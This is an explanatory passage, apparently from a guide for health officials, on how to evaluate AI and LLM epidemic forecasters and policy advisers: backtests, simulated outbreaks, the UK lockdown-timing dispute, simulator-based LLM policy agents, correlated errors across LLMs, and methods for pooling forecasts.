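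Simulated outbreaks avoid the memory problem. A modeller can generate 100 of them with different rates of spread, reporting delays and changes in behaviour. Staff give the AI data from the first few weeks of each outbreak and ask for a 95% prediction interval for four weeks later. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 95 should contain the outcome, and there is only about a 1% chance that fewer than 90 will. Each simulated outbreak is a separate test, unlike forecasts made within a single real season.

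The modeller should also simulate pairs of outbreaks that look identical for five weeks and then diverge, for example because people in one start avoiding crowds. An AI that gives a narrow forecast interval based on those five weeks is overconfident, even if its forecast turns out to be right for one of them. These tests take a modeller a few days, but they cover only the surprises that the simulator's author thought of.

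### Running in parallel

Gibson and colleagues call real-time forecasting in a hub the gold standard for evaluating a model. A forecast recorded before the event can't be influenced by knowledge of the outcome or by later corrections to the data. If a company's model has already taken part in a hub, an agency can get this evidence with little effort by asking the company what the model was called there and looking up its scores.

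The agency also needs to test the AI on the agency's own data. It can record the AI's forecasts every week while officials continue to use their existing ones. Decision-makers shouldn't see the AI's forecasts during the test, because acting on a forecast can make it look wrong. The agency's epidemiologist shouldn't see them either, because they could influence the epidemiologist's own forecasts, which the agency will compare with the AI's.

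After the setup, parallel running might take staff an hour or two a week. The bigger drawback is delay, because a useful record can take 20 weeks or more to build. If the AI is good, officials go without its help for that time. This is a reason to start in an ordinary winter, when the delay does the least harm.

If the agency has saved its data, it can test an LLM more quickly on events after the training cut-off, the date when the model's training data ends. If the cut-off was eight months ago, staff can replay about 35 weeks at once. They need to turn off web search, and the company has to confirm that it hasn't added newer material. That period may include only one wave, though.

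### Testing again after an update

A forecaster's performance can change a great deal from one version to the next. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports the real-time flu forecasting results of Influpaint, which adapts a method for filling in missing parts of pictures. In 2023–24, it ranked 24th of 27 models on WIS, and its 90% intervals contained only 72% of outcomes. After its developers changed the training data and the algorithm, it ranked first of 36 on WIS in 2024–25, though only 11th on relative WIS. An agency that had rejected Influpaint in 2024 would have needed to test it again to notice the improvement.

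A product can also be updated without looking any different. When Google's researchers replaced the LLM in ERA for a flu task, the best score from three attempts ranged from 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro (lower is better). The newer model did better in this case, but the next one may not. An agent like EpiEvolve changes every week as it adds to its notes, even though its LLM stays the same, so staff need to save a copy of the notes with each forecast.

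When the company replaces the model, staff can repeat the tests on past and invented outbreaks in a day or two if they have already set them up. Building a new record of live forecasts takes longer. If a parallel run takes 20 weeks and the company replaces the model every four months, no version will finish its test. The agency can ask in the contract for a version that stays fixed for a year, or for the old and new versions to run side by side.

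| Test | Main cost | What it can't show about a new pathogen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay with the data as they stood | Days of an analyst's time | Whether patterns from known diseases still hold |
| Disguised past turning points | A few more hours | Whether the AI would see a first peak coming |
| Invented outbreaks | A modeller for a few days | How it handles surprises that the simulator leaves out |
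| Events after the training cut-off | A day or two, if the agency saved its data | Anything that ordinary seasons don't contain |
| Parallel running | An hour or two a week, and months of delay | How it would do in the first weeks, before a record exists |
| Retesting after an update | A day or two, then a new live record | The same as the tests it repeats |

The invented county, three weeks into its outbreak, has no time for most of this testing. Even ERA, in its first study, needed six weeks of recent data to choose a program. The health officer's staff can still test the AI on the invented outbreaks and start recording its live forecasts this week. If the AI's intervals are too narrow on the invented outbreaks, the officer has good reason to ignore its prediction of when the beds will fill. If they are wide enough, the officer knows only that the AI has passed an easy test, and should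 keep planning with the hospital counts and the simple growth calculation while the live record builds.

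## Judging claims about what a policy would do

Even an AI forecaster with years of excellent scores could not tell the county's health officer whether to close the schools. That decision depends on how many patients the hospitals would have with the schools closed and how many with them open. The county will see only one of these numbers, so nobody can score the forecaster on the difference.

### Why accurate forecasts don't vouch for advice

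Suppose Advisers C and D both predict that the number of patients will peak at 220 if the schools close, but disagree about what would happen otherwise. The officer closes the schools, and the number peaks at 220.

| | Peak if schools close | Peak if schools stay open | Difference the closure makes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser C | 220 | 400 | 180 |
| Adviser D | 220 | 240 | 20 |
| What happened | 220 | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |

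Both forecasts were perfect. But if C is right, the closure kept the county from running 150 beds short. If D is right, the 250 beds would have been enough anyway, and children missed four weeks of school for very little benefit. Scoring more forecasts made after closures wouldn't show which adviser is right, because the two could keep agreeing about what happens when schools close.

Comparing counties that closed their schools with counties that didn't can mislead, because officials tend to close schools where they expect a wave of infections. Suppose 50 counties see a wave starting, close their schools and have 300 hospital admissions each. Another 50 see no wave, keep their schools open and have 150 each. Without the closures, the counties with a wave would have had 400 each, so closing schools cut their admissions by 25%. A machine-learning model trained on these 100 counties would associate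 closed schools with more admissions. It would forecast admissions well, because a closure is a reliable sign of a wave. But if an official used it to estimate the effect of closing schools, it would wrongly predict that admissions would double.

An LLM has read studies of school closures and may avoid this mistake. Its forecast scores wouldn't show whether it had.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

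A warning can also turn out to be false because people act on it. Such forecasts are called self-defeating, and the modellers used this argument to defend Imperial College London's projections from March 2020.

The projections appeared in the team's Report 9 on 16 March. It put deaths in Great Britain at about 510,000 if neither the government nor the public did anything, and at about 250,000 even with patients isolated, their households quarantined and people over 70 kept away from others. The government announced voluntary restrictions the same day and a national lockdown a week later. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 48,600 people had died in England by 1 July.

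The difference between 510,000 and 48,600 is no test of Report 9, but officials can check what went into its figure:

```
65 million people × 81% infected × 0.9% of infected people die = about 474,000
```

This is close to the published number, which came from a much more detailed model. Later evidence supports some of the inputs. Knock and colleagues put the death rate among infected people at 1.0% at the start of the first wave, slightly above Report 9's 0.9%. They estimated that each case initially infected 2.8 others, while Report 9 had assumed 2.4. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, judged that infections had doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, within the range that Report 9 explored. This support is not independent of the Imperial team, since Ferguson is also one of Knock's co-authors.

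The weak input is the 81% infection rate. For that many people to catch the virus, the public would have had to keep mixing as usual while the hospitals overflowed, which the Imperial team itself called unlikely. The figure of 510,000 deaths was a reasonable estimate for a scenario that nobody expected. Subtracting the actual deaths from it and crediting the government with the difference is misleading, because many people would have stayed at home without any order.

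If a modeller or an LLM always predicts disaster unless officials act, and officials always act, the predictions can never be proved wrong. The warnings that officials ignored are more useful for judging the adviser's record, although even then the public may have reacted on its own. Officials can also ask for two forecasts before they decide, one with the measure and one without. Comparing the one that applies with what later happened tests half of the advice.

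### Separating wrong assumptions from poor models

When a scenario projection is wrong, either the assumed events didn't happen or the model miscalculated their consequences. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton and colleagues (2023) found a way to tell these apart. The Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project the same scenarios months ahead, much as the Forecast Hub asked teams to forecast the next few weeks.

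The hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. Almost every round had four scenarios, which combined optimistic and pessimistic values for two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant would spread. The organisers hoped that the true value of each factor would fall between the two.

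Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions. They had enough data to check 19, and for 14 of these the real value fell between the two assumed values for at least most of the period. New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The teams had prepared another round, but the hub never released it because Omicron arrived so soon afterward.

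The researchers then scored the models only where the assumptions had roughly held. They dropped every week after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, and for the remaining weeks they kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. Most of the error in these should come from the models, and it was still large. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, while a typical single model's contained about 40%. An official who relied on one team's interval would have been wrong more often than not, even with the right assumptions.

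The ensemble was still useful. Its error was 39% to 58% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change, depending on whether it was projecting cases, admissions or deaths. It was much less useful for anticipating increases, and correctly projected only 24% of them.

The separation also helps to explain individual failures:

| Rounds | Did the assumptions hold? | Did the projections? |
| --- | --- | --- |
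| 6 and 7, on the Delta variant | Yes for how easily Delta spread; for vaccine uptake, only in Round 6 | No, they missed the wave's timing and size |
| 10, just before Omicron | No | Not released |
| 11 and 12, on Omicron | Yes | Yes, for about three months |
| 13, on fading immunity | Yes, as far as anyone could check | No, the models disagreed widely |

In Round 6, for example, better assumptions about Delta's spread or vaccine uptake would not have fixed the projection. Howerton and colleagues suspect that immunity from vaccines faded faster than in the models, and that people changed their behaviour in early summer, when cases were low.

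The method can favour the projections, as the researchers acknowledge, because they chose the closest scenarios after seeing what had happened. The chosen scenarios scored best in only 57% of the comparisons, which suggests that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

The evaluation's omissions are a bigger problem for an official who has to judge a recommendation. Rounds 3 to 5 included assumptions about non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), such as closing schools or limiting gatherings, but Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check those assumptions. They also didn't test the differences between scenarios with and without a measure, though they say this contrast is what matters when deciding whether to introduce it. A contrast can be more accurate than either projection alone. If a model puts admissions 20% too high in both scenarios, the percentage difference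 between them is still right. But if the model has the effect of closing schools wrong, the difference will be wrong too.

The county can use the same approach on a small scale. Staff already have a list of the assumptions behind the LLM's advice (for example, that children won't mix just as much outside school). A month after the decision, they record which assumptions held. If one failed, they can ask the LLM to redo the projection with the true value and the original data otherwise unchanged. Howerton and colleagues suggest this kind of rerun as a better test of the models. With an LLM, staff should do it in a new conversation with web search turned off.

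### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that England should have locked down a week earlier. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in the first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* used the similar phrase "modelling shows".

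The figure comes from Knock and colleagues' model. They fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and antibodies in seven English regions, then ran it again with an earlier lockdown. In the second run, deaths up to 1 July fell by 23,000, from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). If the 48,600 was exactly right, the earlier lockdown could have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Knock and colleagues also warned that it could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had come earlier too, and the 23,000 doesn't account for any deaths from that wave.

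A rough calculation shows why one week could matter so much. If infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days, they multiplied by 3.2 to 3.7 each week. If everything that stopped the growth had happened a week earlier, about 70% of the deaths would then have been avoided. So 48% is not an extreme estimate, provided that infections were growing that fast and the measures did stop the growth.

Humpherson (2026), the head of Britain's statistics regulator, raised two objections in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. One was that "established" and "would have been reduced" made the estimate sound too certain. The other concerned which measures the model had brought forward. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that it had brought forward the voluntary measures as well as the lockdown.

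| | Voluntary measures | Mandatory lockdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
| What a reader of the summary would assume | 16 March | 16 March |
| What the model assumed | 9 March | 16 March |

The 23,000 figure therefore applies to a different policy from the one in the summary. A minister deciding on 16 March could no longer have asked people to stay at home on 9 March. Humpherson said he was questioning only how the Inquiry had presented the evidence, not its conclusions.

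The Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that the wording was "too definitive" and promised stricter checks on future summaries. Connah pointed out that the main report had said more carefully that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths, and he said the finding rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard, not on one model. On the voluntary measures, he replied that the paper had not made its assumption clear and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". The paper was unclear, as Humpherson had also said. That explains how the mistake happened but doesn't correct it, because the number is still an estimate for the other policy.

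Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further. On the day the report came out, they complained that its reasoning "often takes premises at face value" (Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*). They later wrote, "Scenario models are 'what ifs'" (quoted in Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They argued, fairly, that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They were wrong to object that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, because *Science Translational Medicine* published it in 2021.

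The most serious criticism came from statisticians, years before the Inquiry reported. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) used the dates of deaths to estimate when those people had caught the virus. The results suggested that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown, whereas Knock and colleagues had found that infections were still growing quickly in every region just before it.

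In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) then rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model to find out why. They called detail "a double edged sword in epidemiological modelling" because each added detail brings assumptions that are hard to check. Even the simplest version of the model tracks 684 quantities in each region. One especially important assumption was that the rate of transmission could change direction only on chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements, which made any change likely to look like an effect of the announcements. When Wood and Wit instead used the data to estimate when transmission changed, they found that infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for estimating deaths under other lockdown dates.

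If Wood and Wit are right, the voluntary measures and people's own caution may have produced much of the effect that the model attributes to the lockdown. Whatever stopped infections from doubling every four days, bringing it forward by a week would still very probably have saved thousands of lives, but it is unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the legal order.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a different model and also changed the timing of both kinds of measures. It estimated that there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if the measures had come a week earlier. This is just above the range implied by Knock and colleagues' interval, even though the count ends a month sooner. An interval from one model covers only the uncertainty that the model includes, so a second model's estimate can easily fall outside it.

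The Inquiry could have written: "One model estimates that introducing both the voluntary and the mandatory measures a week earlier would have avoided about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, and another estimates about 34,000. Neither shows how many of these deaths an earlier mandatory lockdown alone would have avoided." An official can ask an AI adviser to restate its claims in the same way, naming which measures change, on which dates and compared with what.

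### AI advisers with no record outside a simulator

The Inquiry dealt with a real epidemic, but AI systems that propose policies have mostly shown their skill in simulated ones. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi and colleagues gave each US state an LLM agent that managed travel from other states. In the main experiments, an agent could change when travellers arrived, for example by allowing few at first and more later, but not the total number over the following weeks. A simulator then estimated what would have happened between April and December 2020 under the agents' decisions.

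According to the abstract, the agents reduced infections by 39% and deaths by 27% across states. In the five-state experiment, which the paper describes in most detail, they reduced infections by 26% and deaths by 34%. These are very large effects for a policy that changes only the timing of travellers' arrivals, when the virus was already spreading within the states.

The infections under the agents' policies are simulated. Shi and colleagues write that they compared them with "real-world pandemic outcomes", but their methods section also mentions a "ground-truth simulation", so it is unclear whether the comparison was with the recorded infections or with a simulated version of 2020. The difference could be large, as an invented example shows:

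| | Infections |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded in the real epidemic | 100,000 |
| Simulator, with the policies that governments really used | 80,000 |
| Simulator, with the AI's policies | 72,000 |

The AI's policies appear to cut infections by 28% compared with the recorded infections, but by only 10% compared with the infections the simulator produces under the actual policies. The difference comes from the simulator's error, which would have made the AI appear to prevent 20% of infections even if it had changed nothing. Shi and colleagues adjusted the simulator to match data from the same months, which should limit the error, but neither the main text nor the calibration notes gives its size.

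One of their results suggests that error is not the whole explanation. They also tried random changes to the timing of travel, which did worse than the real policies. If the simulator simply produced too few infections, the random changes should have looked good too. So the agents probably found something that works in the simulator, but this doesn't show that it would work in Texas.

The agents' instructions also included the average number of travellers for the weeks ahead, which no official would have had because it came from records of what later happened. The instructions named the states too, and the LLMs' training data may well have covered the epidemic, which would be another advantage over officials at the time. Shi and colleagues caution that people may not comply with travel rules as the simulator assumes.

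*EpiWorld* reports an even larger benefit, up to 59% fewer hospital admissions over eight weeks. Its developers trained a model on US data from December 2020 to February 2022 to predict how an epidemic would respond to different measures. An LLM agent proposed policies, the model predicted their results, and the agent learned from those predictions. The 59% is also a prediction from that model, so the developers evaluated the policies with the same model they had used to help choose them.

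Choosing the policy that scores best in a model tends to exaggerate its benefit, for the same reason that the best of many backtests looks too good. A high score can reflect the model's error as well as a good policy. Suppose an agent tries 50 policies that would all reduce admissions by 10%, and the model's error for each is typically 10 percentage points either way. The policy with the highest score would appear to reduce admissions by about 32%.

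The developers saw this danger, so they took policies chosen in the learned model and sensibly tested them in a separate, equation-based simulator. Admissions fell by 25.5% there, compared with 22.0% in the learned model, and the six methods they compared ranked in the same order. But they could do this only for an invented epidemic, and the equation-based simulator had produced the learned model's training data. The check shows that the learned model copied that simulator well, but not that either resembles a real epidemic, and no such check exists for the 59%.

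Other results in the paper make the 59% harder to believe. The developers say stricter measures brought little extra benefit during the Omicron wave, the period the 59% comes from. They credit the gain to better timing and targeting, which would have to be remarkably effective to produce a gain that large. In a case study of Ohio during the Delta wave, the agent reduced the peak by only about 6%. The model's forecasts are also overconfident, since its 95% intervals contained about 68% of outcomes.

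The most useful result for a new virus may be a failed test, in which the developers applied lessons the agent had learned during Omicron to a simulated first wave, when nobody was immune. The agent responded too weakly, and outcomes were 12% worse. The invented county is also in a first wave, so an AI adviser that learned from late COVID-19 could make the same mistake there. The developers recommend learning separate lessons for each setting, but in the third week of an outbreak there are no such lessons yet.

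### Finding out while the policy is running

The easiest remedy is a second simulator that was built by a different team and didn't produce the first one's training data. Each simulator should also run the policies that officials really used, so that both results being compared are simulated. If the closure keeps the county below 250 patients in one simulator but not in the other, the recommendation depends on the choice of simulator. Even if the simulators agree, they may share a wrong assumption, such as the 30% cut in transmission taken from the influenza review.

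To test that assumption, the county needs data from the closure itself. Before the schools close, staff can write down what they should see if the LLM is right. The number of patients has been growing by 43% a week. If one round of infections takes about a week, a 30% cut in transmission would stop the growth completely. People admitted in the first two weeks will mostly have caught the virus before the closure, so the effect should show after that. Suppose the hospitals admit 40 patients in the second week:

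| If the closure cuts transmission by | Weekly growth after that | Admissions in the fourth week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 43% | 82 |
| 10% | 29% | 66 |
| 30% | 0% | 40 |

Chance alone could move each of these numbers by 12 to 18. The county could therefore distinguish a 30% cut from no effect, but not a 10% cut. The officer might decide in advance that more than 60 admissions in the fourth week would count against the LLM's claim. The officer would have the result just as the four-week closure ends, in time to decide whether to extend it.

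Fewer admissions than expected wouldn't prove that the closure worked, because frightened people may have started to avoid each other anyway. Staff can compare when infections fell in different age groups to see which explanation fits better. Infections should fall first among schoolchildren if the closure is responsible, but at about the same time at all ages if people have become more careful in general. Closing schools may also change how many children get tested, which could skew the comparison.

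A state can learn more by introducing a measure at different times in different places. Suppose it has 24 school districts and draws lots to decide which 12 close their schools now and which 12 close them three weeks later. Drawing lots stops officials from closing schools first where they expect the worst. If weekly growth in cases typically differs by 20 percentage points from one district to another for other reasons, a gap of more than about 16 points between the two groups' averages would be hard to explain by chance. In an outbreak like the county's, a 30% cut in transmission would produce a gap of 43 points, and a 10% cut would produce a gap of 14. The state would probably detect the larger effect but miss the smaller one. Commuting between districts would shrink any gap.

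If cases grew 43% a week, they would almost triple in the 12 districts that had to wait. Officials who already believe closures work would find that hard to defend, and they might be right. Staggering is easier to justify when officials are lifting a measure, or when there aren't enough staff or tests to introduce it everywhere at once. In those cases some places have to wait anyway, and drawing lots is a fair way to choose them.

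Researchers can run randomised trials of public health measures even during a pandemic. In spring 2021, a team led by Bernadette Young and David Eyre at the University of Oxford randomly divided 201 secondary schools and colleges in England into two groups. In one group, people who had been near an infected pupil or staff member isolated at home for ten days, the normal rule. In the other, they could keep coming to school if they tested negative each day for a week. The rate of infections with symptoms was 4% lower in the schools that used daily testing, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% lower to 22% higher.

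The trial found no sign that letting these pupils stay in school caused more infections, though it couldn't rule out a moderate increase. Even with 201 schools, the interval was wide, which shows how hard it is to get a clear answer. A trial like this can't measure the effect of a national lockdown, and this one came more than a year into the pandemic. An agency that wants such evidence sooner could agree the design with its schools and get ethical approval before the next outbreak, then randomly assign schools the first time they reopen.

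## Getting independent second opinions

A trial that assigns schools at random takes months to arrange, but the county's health officer has to decide this weekend. The officer can still ask other advisers the same question, such as more LLMs, the county's epidemiologist or a university modelling team. Agreement among five advisers means little if they all make the same mistakes, even though it sounds much more convincing than one adviser's opinion.

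### What another adviser adds

Suppose n advisers are equally accurate, and on average their estimates are neither too high nor too low. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the estimates then gives:

```
error variance of the average = error variance of one adviser × [ r + (1 − r)/n ]
```

The error variance is the average squared error. If the advisers' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging five advisers' estimates reduces it to a fifth. If r is 0.6, averaging reduces it only to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of the original, so the five are worth 1/0.68, or about one and a half, independent advisers. Twenty are worth about 1.6, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7, because averaging shrinks only the part of the error that the advisers don't share.

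Averaging advisers' estimates doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every adviser tends to overestimate what school closures achieve, the average will be too high.

### How often LLMs are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. An official who consults the best LLM from each of three companies may therefore get opinions that are less independent than expected.

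Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had LLMs judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors correlated at 0.56. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 among three older models that forecast 568 world events. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, a task close to the officer's.

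| Task | Advisers | Error correlation | Worth this many independent ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting world events | 3 LLMs from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Judging answers | 3 leading LLMs from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Judging answers | 6 leading LLMs | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Judging answers | The same 6 and 5 smaller ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Estimating quantities | 30 answers from different small LLMs | 0.59 | 1.7 |
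| Estimating quantities | 30 answers from one small LLM | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Asking one LLM the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but thirty answers contain barely more information than one (last row).

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the three forecasters are. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who answers "about 50%" is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from another study, which may have measured correlation differently. None of these tests involved advice on an epidemic, so the county can't know the correlation for its own question. The county would be optimistic to assume that it is much lower than in the table.

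Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly gave the same answer as each other.

Several LLMs can all agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem for which all four models gave the energy per mole when the correct answer was per gram. The models had learned the same convention. In an epidemic, several LLMs could similarly report deaths per confirmed case when the officer needs deaths per infection, which may be a much smaller number.

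### Choosing advisers who differ

An adviser who is slightly less accurate but makes different mistakes can be more useful than another copy of the best one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 questions about world events. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but removing it from the best combination worsened the forecasts more than removing any other model. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were nearly interchangeable. The sample was small, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

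Officials have good reason to consult an epidemiologist as well as an LLM, because a second opinion helps more when its errors are less correlated with those of the first. Suppose the epidemiologist is as accurate as the LLM and their errors correlate at 0.2. Averaging the two estimates reduces the error variance to 0.60 of the LLM's alone. Averaging the LLM's estimate with those of 19 equally accurate LLMs, whose errors all correlate at 0.6, reduces it only to 0.62.

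The 0.2 is a guess, and it may be too low. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT resembled the LLMs' across five subject areas, perhaps because the models had learned those biases from human writing. An epidemiologist who asked the same chatbot before replying is also no longer an independent source, so the officer should ask each adviser what they consulted.

Past scores can help with the choice, as long as the answers weren't in the models' training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 LLMs on prediction-market questions. The large commercial models' advantage over the small ones was 35.8% at first, but only 8.9% on questions settled after all the models' training data ended. A weighted average of the models, with weights learned from older questions, still beat every individual model on the newer ones. A county in week three has no such record and should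 start with equal weights.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose Advisers E and F each forecast how many patients the county's hospitals will have in four weeks. E expects frightened people to start avoiding each other, and F doesn't. The county has 250 beds.

| | Median | 95% interval | Chance of more than 250 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser E | 180 | 141 to 219 | Under 0.1% |
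| Adviser F | 280 | 241 to 319 | 93% |
| Quantile average | 230 | 191 to 269 | 16% |
| Linear opinion pool | 230 | 147 to 313 | 47% |

Quantile averaging averages matching percentiles of the forecasts, so the bottom of its 95% interval is 191, halfway between 141 and 241. The linear opinion pool averages the probabilities instead, so it puts the chance of running out of beds at about 47%, halfway between almost zero and 93%. The two methods give the same central estimate, but quantile averaging implies that a shortage is unlikely.

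Here the quantile average is misleading. It gives a 38% chance of between 220 and 240 patients, but each adviser gives that range only a 2% chance. People will either change their behaviour or they won't, and neither adviser expects a result in between.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing a method for combining forecasts based on why they differ. If the advisers have different views of how the epidemic works, their disagreement is real uncertainty, which the linear opinion pool keeps. If they are all estimating the same thing from noisy data, their disagreement is more like measurement error, which quantile averaging cancels.

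In simulated outbreaks where the models disagreed about whether immunity fades, the linear opinion pool forecast total cases better than quantile averaging 84% of the time. Fading immunity hardly affected the peak, which quantile averaging forecast better 54% of the time.

If there are three or more advisers, staff can take the median of the advisers' forecasts at each quantile instead of the average, as the US Forecast Hub mostly did. This limits the effect of a single absurd forecast, but also that of a single adviser who has noticed something the others missed.

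If every adviser's intervals are well calibrated, a linear opinion pool's intervals will be too wide unless the forecasts are identical, and officials may take more drastic action than they need to. This matters less when the advisers are overconfident, as most COVID-19 forecasting teams were. The pool can also work before the advisers have track records. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a linear opinion pool of human experts ranked in the top half of the forecasts on 36 of 44 questions between February and May 2020.

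Staff can calculate both in a few minutes. If E and F had given medians of 220 and 240, with equally wide intervals, the chance of a shortage would be 16% by one method and 19% by the other, so the choice would hardly matter. When the results are as far apart as in the table, the officer should find out why the advisers disagree before using either number.

### Second opinions on what to do

Advisers can also compare policies. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 modelling groups to compare four reopening options for an imaginary US county of about 100,000 people. The county's non-essential workplaces had closed by May 2020. The groups used 17 models to compare the options over six months, with schools closed throughout.

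After the groups submitted their first projections, everyone saw the results without the other groups' names, so that nobody would defer to a famous team. An independent facilitator then led a discussion, and the groups revised their projections in a second round.

The discussion showed that the groups had understood the question differently, which would otherwise have looked like scientific disagreement. Some counted the days of closure from the start of the projection and others from the first stay-at-home order. One option, reopening when cases fell to 1% of their peak, was useless because cases never fell that low in several models, so the organisers changed the threshold to 5%.

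| Option | Median infections, compared with reopening at once | Median days closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay closed for six months | 82% fewer | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall below 5% of their peak | 66% fewer | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% fewer | 96 |
| Reopen at once | – | 0 |

The models mostly agreed on this ranking for infections, deaths and peak hospital numbers, but their estimates of the sizes varied widely. Most single models had less than half the uncertainty of the combined result. In the combined result, staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak led to similar median peaks in hospital numbers, but the chance of exceeding 200 beds was 11% for staying closed and 34% for reopening.

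Shea and colleagues call the agreement on ranking unexpected, given how little anyone knew about the measures at the time. But the models may have agreed because they shared an assumption found in almost any epidemic model, that fewer contacts mean fewer infections. The ranking also reverses if the aim is to keep workplaces open, so an official couldn't rely on it to choose an option. A ranking wouldn't be enough for the officer in the invented county either, who already expects that closing schools would reduce infections and needs to know by how much.

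The project compared its projections with outcomes in 84 real counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders. The median number of deaths was 48 in the real counties and 73 in the combined projection, which had a 50% interval of 12 to 228. This is reasonable evidence for the projection under stay-at-home orders, but it doesn't test the projected differences between options.

The final results arrived in July, two months after the imaginary county had to decide. With LLMs, staff could run both rounds in an afternoon. They would ask each model separately, check the answers for different interpretations of the question, then reword the question and ask again in new conversations.

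Officials shouldn't let the LLMs read each other's answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of small models do so for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error the models shared hardly changed. Officials would see near-perfect agreement on an answer that was no more accurate than before.

If the advisers' projections aren't comparable, staff can combine their rankings as votes. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* tested this on two outbreaks, and every voting rule led to the same measures as ranking by the average projection. Adding models with random errors had little effect on the results, but adding biased models changed them, so LLMs that share a bias are a bigger danger than LLMs that make random errors.

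### Whether consensus hides dissent

The UK's pandemic modelling committee, SPI-M-O, routinely combined results from different models. Chapter 5 of an independent report on the UK's pandemic response describes how, from about May 2020, the committee combined estimates of the reproduction number from at least three models, and often more than ten, weighting them equally. It also combined short-term projections, but not long-term scenarios, which rested on different assumptions. Instead, it tried to learn from the differences between those scenarios.

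Three models is a sensible minimum. If errors correlate at 0.6, three models give two thirds of the improvement that an unlimited number would. Using several models also helps catch mistakes that only one team has made, such as a coding error, which an official with a single model might never notice.

Critics object that a consensus figure can hide the estimate of the one adviser who is right. In early 2020, according to *Epidemic interventions*, Imperial College's model used a doubling time of five days, while researchers at the University of Manchester thought infections in Europe were doubling in closer to three days. Over three weeks, infections would grow 18-fold at the slower rate and 128-fold at the faster one.

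A compromise of four days would have improved the central estimate, because Ferguson's later range for mid-March was 3.7 to 4.2 days. But an official who heard only "four days" would have planned for 38-fold growth without knowing that a serious research group thought it could be three times worse.

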